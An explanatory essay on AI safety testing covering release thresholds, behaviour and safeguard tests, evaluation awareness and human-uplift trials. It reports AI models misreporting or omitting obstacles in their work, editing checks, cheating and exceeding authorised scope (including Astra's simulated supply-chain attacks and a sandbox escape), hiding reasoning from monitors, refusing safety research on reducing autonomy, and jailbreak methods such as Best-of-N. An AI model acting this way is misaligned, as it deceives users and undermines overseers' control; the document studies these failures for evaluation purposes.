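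Mowshowitz also disputes a separate decision, that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed a threshold for speeding up AI research. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. That estimate concerned a different internal model, but Mowshowitz considers the two reasonably close in ability.

MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Mythos 5.1 from September, notes that Anthropic depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The newest automatic test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of was from May. Trials with specialists are more realistic than question sets, but they are slow and involve few people, so a developer can't repeat them for every version.

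Anthropic has changed its policy to suit these conditions. hugobowne's *Section 2*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that since February 2026 the company has put less emphasis on whether a model is above or below a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. An overall assessment is more honest when the evidence is mixed, because a model just below a threshold is hardly safer than one just above it. It also makes the decision harder for outsiders to check, because they have no stated number to compare the results with.

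According to Chan, once a model can do dangerous things, the developer has to argue that it can't do them when it is closely watched and its safeguards are in place. The evidence has to come from attacking the safeguards and observing what the model does when it has the chance to misbehave.

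## What tests of behaviour, safeguards and trustworthiness show

"Safety testing" covers several kinds of test, and a system can pass one while failing another. Suppose a shop connects an AI agent to its orders and email. To test behaviour, the shop might check whether the agent issues unauthorised refunds or falsely claims to have sent an email. To test safeguards, someone could pose as a criminal and try to get the agent to write malicious software. The shop also needs to know whether the agent reveals one customer's address to another, or gives worse service to people with foreign names. These questions come under what NIST, the US standards agency, calls trustworthiness.

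Behaviour and safeguards need separate tests because harm can come from people misusing a model or from the model acting without authorisation. OpenAI distinguishes these two routes to harm in its account of the work that led to GPT-6 Astra. A filter that blocks requests for malicious software won't stop an agent from deleting files during an ordinary job, since the user never asked for anything forbidden. An agent can also delete files without authorisation during training, before it is released.

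Safety tests also use different settings from capability evaluations. For an update to GPT-5.6 in August 2026, OpenAI ran its capability tests at maximum effort and its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, because that is how most people use the model. Testing safety at the lowest setting makes sense for a chatbot, but it is less informative about an agent that works for hours and has many more chances to find a way round a restriction.

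### How testers measure behaviour

A typical behaviour test gives a model a task, some tools and a rule that makes the task harder. For example, a tester plants an unfixable bug in a program, then asks an agent to make the program pass its checks and forbids it to edit them. A well-behaved agent reports that it failed, but another may edit the checks and claim success. The tester runs the task many times and counts how often the agent breaks the rule.

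How often an agent takes a rule-breaking shortcut in a test depends heavily on how tempting the tester made it, so the rate doesn't predict how often the agent will break rules at work. Comparing two models on the same test is more informative.

To measure honesty, the tester compares the agent's final message with the log of what it did. If 3 of 40 checks failed and the agent writes that everything works, the message is false, however good the code is. Omissions are harder to score. If the agent writes "I fixed the bug" without mentioning that it skipped the checks, it has said nothing untrue, so someone has to decide whether the user would have wanted to know.

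Capability evaluations can also produce evidence about behaviour. In its cyber tests, the UK's AISI counts it as cheating when a model takes an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to achieve the goal. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), every model AISI tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests.

AISI has people read the test transcripts so that cheating doesn't inflate its capability scores. To the best of its knowledge, its published results contain no undetected cheating. However, this check depends on the readers noticing the cheating, and AISI expects that more capable models could cheat in unforeseen ways or try harder to hide it.

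Some behaviour would be so serious that testers look for it even though they may never see it. To test for sabotage of safety research, AISI gives a model a research task, such as adjusting the autonomy of a hypothetical future model, and checks whether it deliberately does the work badly. In a newer version of the test, the transcript already contains the start of a sabotage attempt, and AISI checks whether the model continues it. AISI can therefore test whether a model would stop sabotage already under way, even if the model never starts any itself.

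AISI's first round of these tests, in 2025, found no sabotage by GPT-5 or three Claude models. Two of the Claude models often refused to do the research, particularly when it involved reducing a model's autonomy. An open refusal is much less dangerous than sabotage because the researcher can see it, but the work still doesn't get done.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest public case of a model that got better at its tasks but wasn't released because of its behaviour. OpenAI had planned to launch it in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, in October 2026, but on 28 September the company confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it would not.

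According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra wrote better than GPT-6 Astra, handled complex jobs on its own and was less prone to "laziness". She said it also sometimes misled users about what it had done, and occasionally continued a task without checking with them or used outside tools and services when this could be risky. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that the model did poorly on instruction-following tests.

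OpenAI explained the delay only briefly. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

Persistence had both good and bad effects in the model that escaped its sandbox to post on GitHub, and training may reward both equally. Suppose an agent has to update a website, but the password it was given doesn't work. It keeps looking and may find the correct password in the project's instructions or a colleague's private password in an old email. If the agent's training rewarded only finished websites, it would earn the same reward for using either password. It would also earn that reward if its final message didn't mention using the colleague's password, unless someone compared the message with the log.

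According to Engadget, OpenAI planned to look for the root cause and to reward the correct behaviour when training later models. It would also keep the same base model, which is the network before this training shapes its behaviour. The company presumably thinks it can correct the fault without starting again.

Beaumont, writing for the Associated Press, reported that OpenAI had delayed the model, while AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI would not release it. Later events fit AFP's account better. On 17 November, OpenAI released a different version, GPT-6.2 Astra, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the earlier one as scrapped.

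OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6 Astra's successor scored 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The successor's behaviour improved less clearly. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developer intends. But they were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

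OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of incomplete reporting, so it is uncomfortable that the new models are worse than GPT-6 Astra in this respect. They may still be much better than the cancelled version, since OpenAI compared them with GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow. He has a point about the challenge at least, because an agent that works longer and has access to more accounts can do more damage each time it oversteps.

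Academics quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the September decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and noted that the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. OpenAI publicly described the failures but not how often they happened, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra was reckless or only slightly worse than its predecessor.

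Baronchelli's research shows that tests of single agents can't always predict how agents will behave together, because the size of the group can change the outcome. A company whose customers run agents in teams would have to test teams as well.

### Two tests of GPT-6 Astra with opposite results

OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra, the version it did release, its "most aligned model". Part of its evidence was a new test based on the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from a hacking test and planted a second answer in the surrounding software, which the model was not authorised to search. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the public product, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra never did.

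AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra in a simulation and found the opposite trend. It counted the runs in which a model completed a supply-chain attack (an attack on software that other programs depend on) against targets outside the scope of its task.

| Share of runs in which the model left its scope | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test | No figure | 48% | 0% |
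| AISI's simulation | 0% | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes a test in which AISI used no live systems and switched off the classifiers, the filters designed to block this kind of activity in the product. AISI then rewrote the instructions to make clear that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, but Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on simulated internet targets.

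Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The two older models never asked. A test that counted only requests for permission would therefore have ranked Astra as the best behaved of the three.

These results are for GPT-6 Astra, the model named in the title of AISI's post. Some press reports attributed them to GPT-6.1 Astra, an easy mistake because both stories appeared on 28 September.

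The published percentages match 14 attacks in 48 runs for Astra and 3 in 48 for Sol. If those counts are right, Astra's attack rate would be about 23 percentage points higher than Sol's, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 to 37, and chance would be a poor explanation for the difference. GPT-5.5's record of no attacks would be weaker evidence that it differs from Sol, because a model with Sol's rate would have no attacks in 48 runs about 5% of the time.

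The two tests can give different results because they give the model different opportunities to misbehave. A model may have learned to leave a planted answer alone without learning the general rule that it should stay within its authority. OpenAI had strengthened its alignment training after the July incident and based its test on the same incident, so a good result was unsurprising. Fazl Barez of Oxford, whom the Science Media Centre also quotes, warns that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem doesn't necessarily fix the problem. He wants evidence that the improvement holds beyond those tests. AISI's simulation is a reason to doubt that Astra's improvement did.

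AISI thinks the most serious weakness in its result is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them. The institute still considers it possible that Astra would attempt such an attack outside a simulation. It had seen another developer's model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, pursue an unsanctioned supply-chain attack during one of the institute's cyber evaluations.

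### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises it is being tested. A model that rarely misbehaves in tests may behave well in general, or only when it thinks it is being tested.

Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found evidence of this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information that matters to the task. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of test runs. The researchers also varied how much the model reasoned about being tested. It took fewer covert actions when it believed it was in a test and more when it didn't, so they could not rule out that awareness of being tested explained part of the improvement. In one experimental training run, references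 to being evaluated in the model's reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6%.

A little arithmetic shows how awareness can distort a comparison. If a model recognises a share *a* of the tests, misbehaves at the rate *r*₀ when it doesn't recognise one and at the rate *r*₁ when it does, the tester will observe

$$r_{\text{observed}} = (1-a)\,r_0 + a\,r_1$$

Suppose two models both misbehave in 10% of the cases they take to be real and never in a test they recognise. The older model recognises 20% of the tests and the newer one 80%. The tester will record misbehaviour in 8% of tests for the older model and 2% for the newer one. The newer model will appear to misbehave a quarter as often, even though both behave the same outside the tests.

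Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse than it would in real use. A person might drive a car off a bridge in a video game because the car isn't real, and a model may likewise harm targets it identifies as imaginary. AISI's 29.2% would then overestimate what Astra would do in a real network.

Testers can exclude runs in which the model's reasoning mentions a test, but this misses runs in which the model recognises the test without saying so. Astra seems to have done this often. Transformer reports that the model was remarkably aware of being evaluated and could manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. Apollo Research considers a low rate of misbehaviour weak evidence when awareness is this high, and OpenAI acknowledges the same limit in Astra's system card. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI then saw more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, which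 was also better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests.

One response is to make the tests more realistic. AISI modified Petri, a tool in which one language model plays the user and simulates the surroundings for another, and then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare transcripts from the original and modified versions. Claude judged the transcripts from AISI's version less like a test 74% of the time, while 50% would mean no difference. But it is difficult to hide every clue. In April 2026, AISI placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sealed-off environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research.

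### Replaying real work

Testers can also use real requests from past conversations, which contain fewer clues that the model is being tested because testers don't have to imagine what a user would write. OpenAI's method of having a new model rewrite the last reply in old conversations works well for chat, where the tester needs only one message.

Agents are harder to replay. Suppose the old agent opened a file called `orders.csv`, and the record contains what it read. If the new agent searches the customer's email instead, the record has no result for that search, so something, usually another language model, has to invent a plausible one. A long job may need hundreds of invented results, and any of them can contain a mistake that reveals to the agent that it is being tested.

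According to the OpenAI safety overview, OpenAI used a simulation of this kind for GPT-6 Astra, based on about 54,000 tasks from internal use of Codex. These tasks are far more varied than a few dozen written scenarios. But the company's staff are mostly skilled programmers who know what these agents do wrong, and the public will give vaguer instructions. By the rule of three, a behaviour that never appeared in 54,000 independent and realistic tasks could still occur as often as about once in 18,000 tasks.

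Replayed traffic is therefore good for measuring common faults, such as small omissions in reports. Rare, serious faults still require tests designed to elicit them, and the model is most likely to recognise those as tests.

### Whether refusals and filters hold

A safeguard test starts with a list of things the system should not help with. Testers ask for help with these directly, then try to get round the refusals with a jailbreak, a way of wording or arranging a request that defeats the safeguards. They record how many attempts succeed, or how long a skilled person needs to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any forbidden request.

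The AI Security Institute's testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one generation of models and several hours for the next, a roughly 40-fold increase. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, December 2025) also reports that every system tested remained vulnerable to some bypass and that protection varied across companies.

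A safeguard that takes experts several hours to break will deter casual users, but it is less of an obstacle to a determined group. The group needs to find a universal jailbreak only once and can then share it until the developer notices. Hours of human work may also become a poor measure of how hard a system is to jailbreak, because in February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

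Ordinary randomness also makes refusals less reliable. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four small, freely downloadable models, 20 times each, with different temperatures and random seeds. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests were refused in some runs and answered in others. Some of these changes may be judging errors, because a language model judged the replies. Larger commercial models may also be more consistent. The result is still a good reason to test each request more than once.

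A model has to refuse a harmful request every time, so the relevant measure is pass^k, the probability that it refuses on all k attempts. If a model refuses a request 99% of the time, someone who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 40% chance of getting an answer. Attackers can do better by varying the request. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made small random changes to forbidden requests and sent GPT-4o up to 10,000 versions of each. They got harmful answers to 89% of the requests.

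Developers add filters outside the model partly for this reason. Filters also block some legitimate requests, so tests have to measure that too. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a filter catches 95% of dangerous requests while wrongly blocking 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it will block 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so more than 99% of the requests it blocks will be harmless. The developer could loosen the filter, which would let more dangerous requests through, or have it send suspicious requests to a slower, more accurate check.

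A new version of a model can also undo earlier gains. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, so it adjusted what they refuse in high-risk areas. Mowshowitz thinks this partly solved the problem. Developers therefore have to repeat safeguard tests for each release, even if the new model is better in every other respect.

For models with published weights, testers also need to know whether a safeguard survives retraining. AISI reported in October 2026 that leaving dangerous material out of protein models' training data was effective and did little damage to their other abilities, but that the protection would not necessarily last through further training.

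### NIST's wider list

A system that refuses every dangerous request and stays within its instructions can still be unfit for a bank or a hospital. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. The questions and tests in this table apply these characteristics to the shop's agent.

| Characteristic | What the shop needs to know | A possible test |
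|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Does the agent handle orders correctly each time? | Run realistic tasks repeatedly |
| Safe | Could it endanger people or property? | Give it orders for hazardous goods |
| Secure and resilient | Can outsiders take control of it? | Hide instructions in an incoming email |
| Accountable and transparent | Who answers for mistakes, and what can customers find out? | Review the logs and the division of responsibilities |
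| Explainable and interpretable | Can staff find out why it refused a refund? | Change the reason it gave and see whether the decision changes |
| Privacy-enhanced | Does it reveal personal data? | Ask for another customer's details |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Does it treat similar customers alike? | Change only the name in a request |

NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition for the other characteristics of trustworthiness, so performance belongs on this list too. Accountability differs from the others because no test of the model can establish it. The shop has to decide who reads the complaints and who can switch the agent off.

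NIST warns that the characteristics of trustworthy AI can conflict and that an organisation has to balance them for each use. A shop that deletes its logs quickly protects its customers' privacy but loses the records it would need to explain a decision.

Even a single characteristic can contain a conflict. Suppose the agent flags refund claims that look fraudulent, and two towns each send 1,000 claims. In both towns, it catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claims, so its error rates are equal.

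| | Fraudulent claims | Fraudulent claims flagged | Honest claims flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 200 | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| Town B | 100 | 80 | 45 | 64% |

A flagged customer in town B is nearly twice as likely to be innocent as one in town A (36% compared with 20%). The shop could adjust the agent until flagged customers were equally likely to be innocent in both towns, but the error rates would then differ between the towns. As long as the agent makes mistakes and one town has more fraud, both measures can't be the same across the towns except in special cases. Somebody has to choose which kind of fairness matters here before the test can have a pass mark.

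### Whether a safety score adds anything to a capability score

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether more capable models always score better on safety tests. If they did, a developer could skip those tests and infer the results from capability benchmarks. The title refers to presenting ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety.

They collected the scores of dozens of models on standard benchmarks and put the scores for each benchmark on a common scale. They then reduced each model's results to a single capability score with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. If *z*ᵢⱼ is model *i*'s score on benchmark *j*, and *w*ⱼ is that benchmark's weight, the capability score is

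$$c_i = \sum_j w_j z_{ij}$$

Finally, they measured how closely the models' order on each safety benchmark matched their order on capability. With *m* models and no ties, the usual rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

where *d*ᵢ is the difference between model *i*'s two ranks. If five models have the same order on both lists except that the top two swap places, the correlation is 0.9. Unrelated lists would give a figure near 0.

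Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests for misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgement, each had a correlation of around 0.8 with models' ability. A company that trained a larger model would probably raise both scores without doing any work on safety. The correlation was strongly negative for a test that rates models as safer if they know less about weapons, so more capable models tended to score worse. Scores on some bias tests correlated only weakly with ability.

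A test score that correlates highly with capability results adds little that a developer couldn't have guessed from those results, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence for a release. The test can still be useful. If larger models really do repeat fewer misconceptions, their users benefit.

These figures are from 2024, and most come from tests in which a model answers questions. Later results on agents do not follow this pattern. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was a meaningful advance on GPT-5.5 in cybersecurity but was also more likely to go beyond what the user intended. GPT-6.1 Astra improved at long tasks but got worse at staying within its authority. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, behaviour improved on OpenAI's test but worsened on AISI's.

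A handful of models from one company is enough to show that a developer can't infer an agent's behaviour from its ability and has to test both, but not enough to establish a general correlation between the two in either direction.

### Whether safety belongs to the model

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that whether an output is safe depends mostly on its context, which the model often lacks. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal emails people to trick them into opening a harmful link. The rest of the email may be identical to an ordinary message from a bank or an employer. A model that refused to write such messages would fail many honest customers, and the criminal could still write the text by hand.

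They conclude that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model. An email provider, for example, can see the link, the sender's history and the thousand other people who received the same message. They also think red teams should focus less on whether a model can be made to say something objectionable and more on what attackers could do with it, so that defenders get a warning.

The argument is strong for phishing, and the success of jailbreaks supports it. It is weaker for agents that exceed their authority, because no criminal is hiding the context from them. AISI tested three models in the same kind of simulation with their filters off. The rate of completed attacks ranged from zero to 29.2%, and most of that difference must come from the models.

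The rate still depends on the test conditions. AISI would have measured a different rate with the classifiers on or with a person answering Astra's requests for permission. The rate is useful to know because models can differ under the same conditions, just as petrol catches fire more easily than oak although both need oxygen to burn.

For a release decision, it helps to test the model both with and without its outer safeguards. The test with safeguards is closest to what most customers will get. Testing without them shows how much the results depend on the filters, and is more relevant to vetted customers who receive the model with some filters removed.

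## How results change when people use or check the system

Most of the tests described so far leave out the user. Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache decides which symptoms to mention and whether to believe the reply, and a programmer reads an agent's code before accepting it. People can get much worse results with a model than it would produce alone, or they can catch its mistakes. A model's score may therefore not predict how useful it will be or how much it would help someone do harm.

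### What random assignment adds

Comparing people who use AI with people who don't is an unreliable way to measure its effect. If a company's best programmers are the first to try a coding agent, they will finish more work than their colleagues whether or not the agent helps. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign the AI at random, so the two groups differ in other respects only by luck, and they can calculate how large a difference luck would produce.

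A trial can still go wrong after participants are randomly assigned to groups. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists hazards such as people in the control group using AI, team members sharing what they have learned, and the developer updating the model during the trial. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, adds that search engines increasingly include AI, so ordinary internet access may give a control group some AI help.

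When people in the control group secretly use the AI system, it looks less effective than it is. Suppose the system raises success on a task from 40% to 60%. If a quarter of the control group uses it, that group will succeed 45% of the time, and the measured benefit will shrink from 20 percentage points to 15.

### Medical advice that gets lost on the way

In a trial published in Nature Medicine in February 2026, Andrew Bean of Oxford, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks, and his colleagues tested whether chatbots help the public make medical decisions. heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* reports that they recruited 1,298 people in Britain and gave each person one of ten everyday scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to say what the illness might be and what to do about it, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance.

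The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups each had a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group could use any resource, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios to the models directly.

| | Named a relevant illness | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a model | At most 34.5% | About 43% |
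| People with other sources | 47% | About 43% |

People with a chatbot did 12.5 points worse at naming the illness than people without one. If the groups were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for this gap is roughly 5 to 20 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

According to heise, the chat logs show that the models named at least one correct illness in 65% to 73% of cases, well below 94.9%, and that participants had often left out details the model needed. Participants then missed about half of the correct suggestions. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) explains that the replies often mixed good and bad recommendations, which users struggled to tell apart. The models also gave very different answers when questions were worded slightly differently.

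Better communication between participants and the models would have helped less with the second question. The models alone chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time, so if participants had given the model every detail and followed its advice exactly, their accuracy would have risen by about 13 percentage points.

The researchers also compared the trial results with the models' scores on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The models did better on the exam questions than with real people in 26 of 30 comparisons, and some exam scores above 80% corresponded to user results below 20%. A hospital that chose a chatbot for patients by its exam score would have learned very little about how well patients would do with it.

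Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg, quoted by heise, finds the comparison with models "alone" somewhat misleading because people experienced with language models probably wrote those queries. Her objection to the 94.9% figure is fair, though it also supports the view that a model's results depend on who is asking. It doesn't affect the comparison between 34.5% and 47%, since both results came from ordinary people.

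The trial has other weaknesses. Participants read about symptoms they didn't have, whereas a real patient can check for a stiff neck and has more reason to keep asking questions. All three models date from spring 2024 and were nearly two years old when the results came out. Newer models may ask better follow-up questions. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports that the researchers concluded none of the three was "ready for deployment in direct patient care", and the evidence supports that conclusion for those models.

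### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

Programmers are much better placed than patients to check what an AI system tells them, but checking takes time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at METR with 16 developers of large public software projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average and received $150 an hour.

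They supplied 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and predicted how long each one would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for that task. When they could, they mainly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading models in the first half of 2025. The researchers measured the change in working time as

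$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI forbidden}} - 1$$

A negative value means that AI saved time. The result was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%, so a task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder, so the researchers corrected for this using the developers' own predictions.

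The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists predicted a saving of 39%, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%. AI had actually slowed the developers down, so a company that relied on its testers' impressions would have been wrong about the direction of the effect.

In screen recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and reviewing. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They knew their projects so well that the AI had little to add, and it lacked the unwritten knowledge they relied on.

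Becker and colleagues found early evidence that agents working alone could often get the core of such a task right but left out documentation or important tests. A benchmark that only checks whether the code works would count some of these attempts as successes, although the project's reviewers would have sent them back.

The slowdown doesn't apply to all programmers. In a trial with 96 Google engineers, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), *How much does AI impact development speed?*, estimated that AI cut the time for a complex task by about 21%, also with a wide confidence interval. The trial used different tools and involved different work from METR's. An AI assistant has more chances to save time on a new or unfamiliar program than on one the developer has known for years.

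METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and lower pay ($50 an hour). METR (2026) reports results for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals include zero. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but considers these figures very weak evidence of the size of the speedup. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

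Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts seven of them to eight hours each and the other three to two hours each, saving 38% of the total time. If she keeps those three out of the trial because she doesn't want to do them by hand, the researchers will measure a saving of only 20%. The first trial may have had some of this bias too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

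Some developers in the second trial also ran several agents at once, so they could no longer say how long any one task had taken. METR is therefore trying other methods. In one experiment, METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 coding sessions by seven of its own staff and estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 times to 13 times, which the author treats as a soft upper bound. People give agents many jobs they would never have done by hand, so the time "saved" on those jobs is worth less than it seems. Surveys are even easier to run, but METR (2026) warns that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately, as the first trial had shown.

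### Novices in a biology laboratory

In a trial about misuse, a benefit to the user is evidence of risk. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that resembles making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that isn't known to cause disease as a stand-in.

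Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Neither group was taught the laboratory techniques, and the people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

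Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. An 80% chance of detecting that doubling would take about 400 people in each group, more than five times as many as took part, by the same kind of calculation that Miller uses for benchmark questions.

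After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues chose to combine all five tasks of the trial in one statistical model. They estimated that AI models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper limit matches the one for the core tasks by coincidence. The estimated probability that AI models help at all is 85.5%. This analysis deserves less weight than the comparison the researchers had registered beforehand.

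More detailed records also suggest a modest benefit. The researchers divided the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models completed 21 of them. People with models succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%) and did so about six days sooner. The models were less useful for assembling DNA, where they frequently suggested wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because hand movements are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

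A result of "5.2% compared with 6.6%" does not show that these models are safe. The result is statistically uncertain, and the harm also depends on how many people try. If 100 groups each have a 5% chance of success, the expected number of successes is five. A model that multiplies that chance by 1.4 raises the expected number to seven, and one that multiplies it by 2.62 raises it to about 13. An increase that a trial can barely detect may still matter a great deal when one success could kill many people.

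Other users could also be more capable than the participants, who had four hours of training in using language models. Of the participants with access to a model, 40% never uploaded a picture of their work. A determined group could practise for longer, hire someone with experience, or build better tools around the model. For this reason, Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Most of the models also predate July 2025, more than a year before GPT-6 Astra far outscored virologists on written troubleshooting questions.

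However, the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so completing them all would not show that a person could run such a project alone.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a much larger effect on work done entirely at a computer. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four task sets that allowed the comparison. The two studies are compatible, since models can supply knowledge much more easily than manual skill.

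The models alone often did better than the novices using them, as in the medical trial. A benchmark can therefore exaggerate how much a product helps its users, and a misuse trial with novices can understate what a more skilled user would get from the same model. A developer whose threshold concerns help to novices needs results from both the model alone and novices using it, because users may learn to get more out of a model after its release.

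### How much checking a system needs

In the trials above, people decided for themselves when to trust the AI. A company can instead set a rule for which answers a person must check. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose such a rule and test whether it works. Nearly all the researchers work at Scale AI, which sells evaluation services and so stands to gain if businesses decide they need this kind of testing.

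The READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment) method was demonstrated on audits of patient records. An agent might have to determine whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It searches the record, applies the clinical standard, and answers yes, no, or one of two kinds of "cannot tell". It also gives a confidence level for its answer.

The first step is to define success for this kind of work. Here, the agent's verdict has to match the reference verdict, and a correct "cannot tell" counts as a success. A stricter company could also require the agent to cite the right evidence.

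The second step is to choose the cheapest rule that is reliable enough. The rule in the demonstration accepts an answer if the agent's stated confidence is above a cut-off and sends the case to a person otherwise. If the company accepts a share *c* of the answers unchecked, a fraction *a* of those are correct, and the reviewers get a fraction *h* of the remaining cases right, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

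$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,h$$

Reviewers cost money, so the cheapest rule sends them the fewest cases while keeping *R* high enough. Chatrath and colleagues used 375 cases to choose the cut-off. Their target was 76%, but they required 81% on these cases because a rule that barely meets the target on the cases used to choose it will often miss it on new ones.

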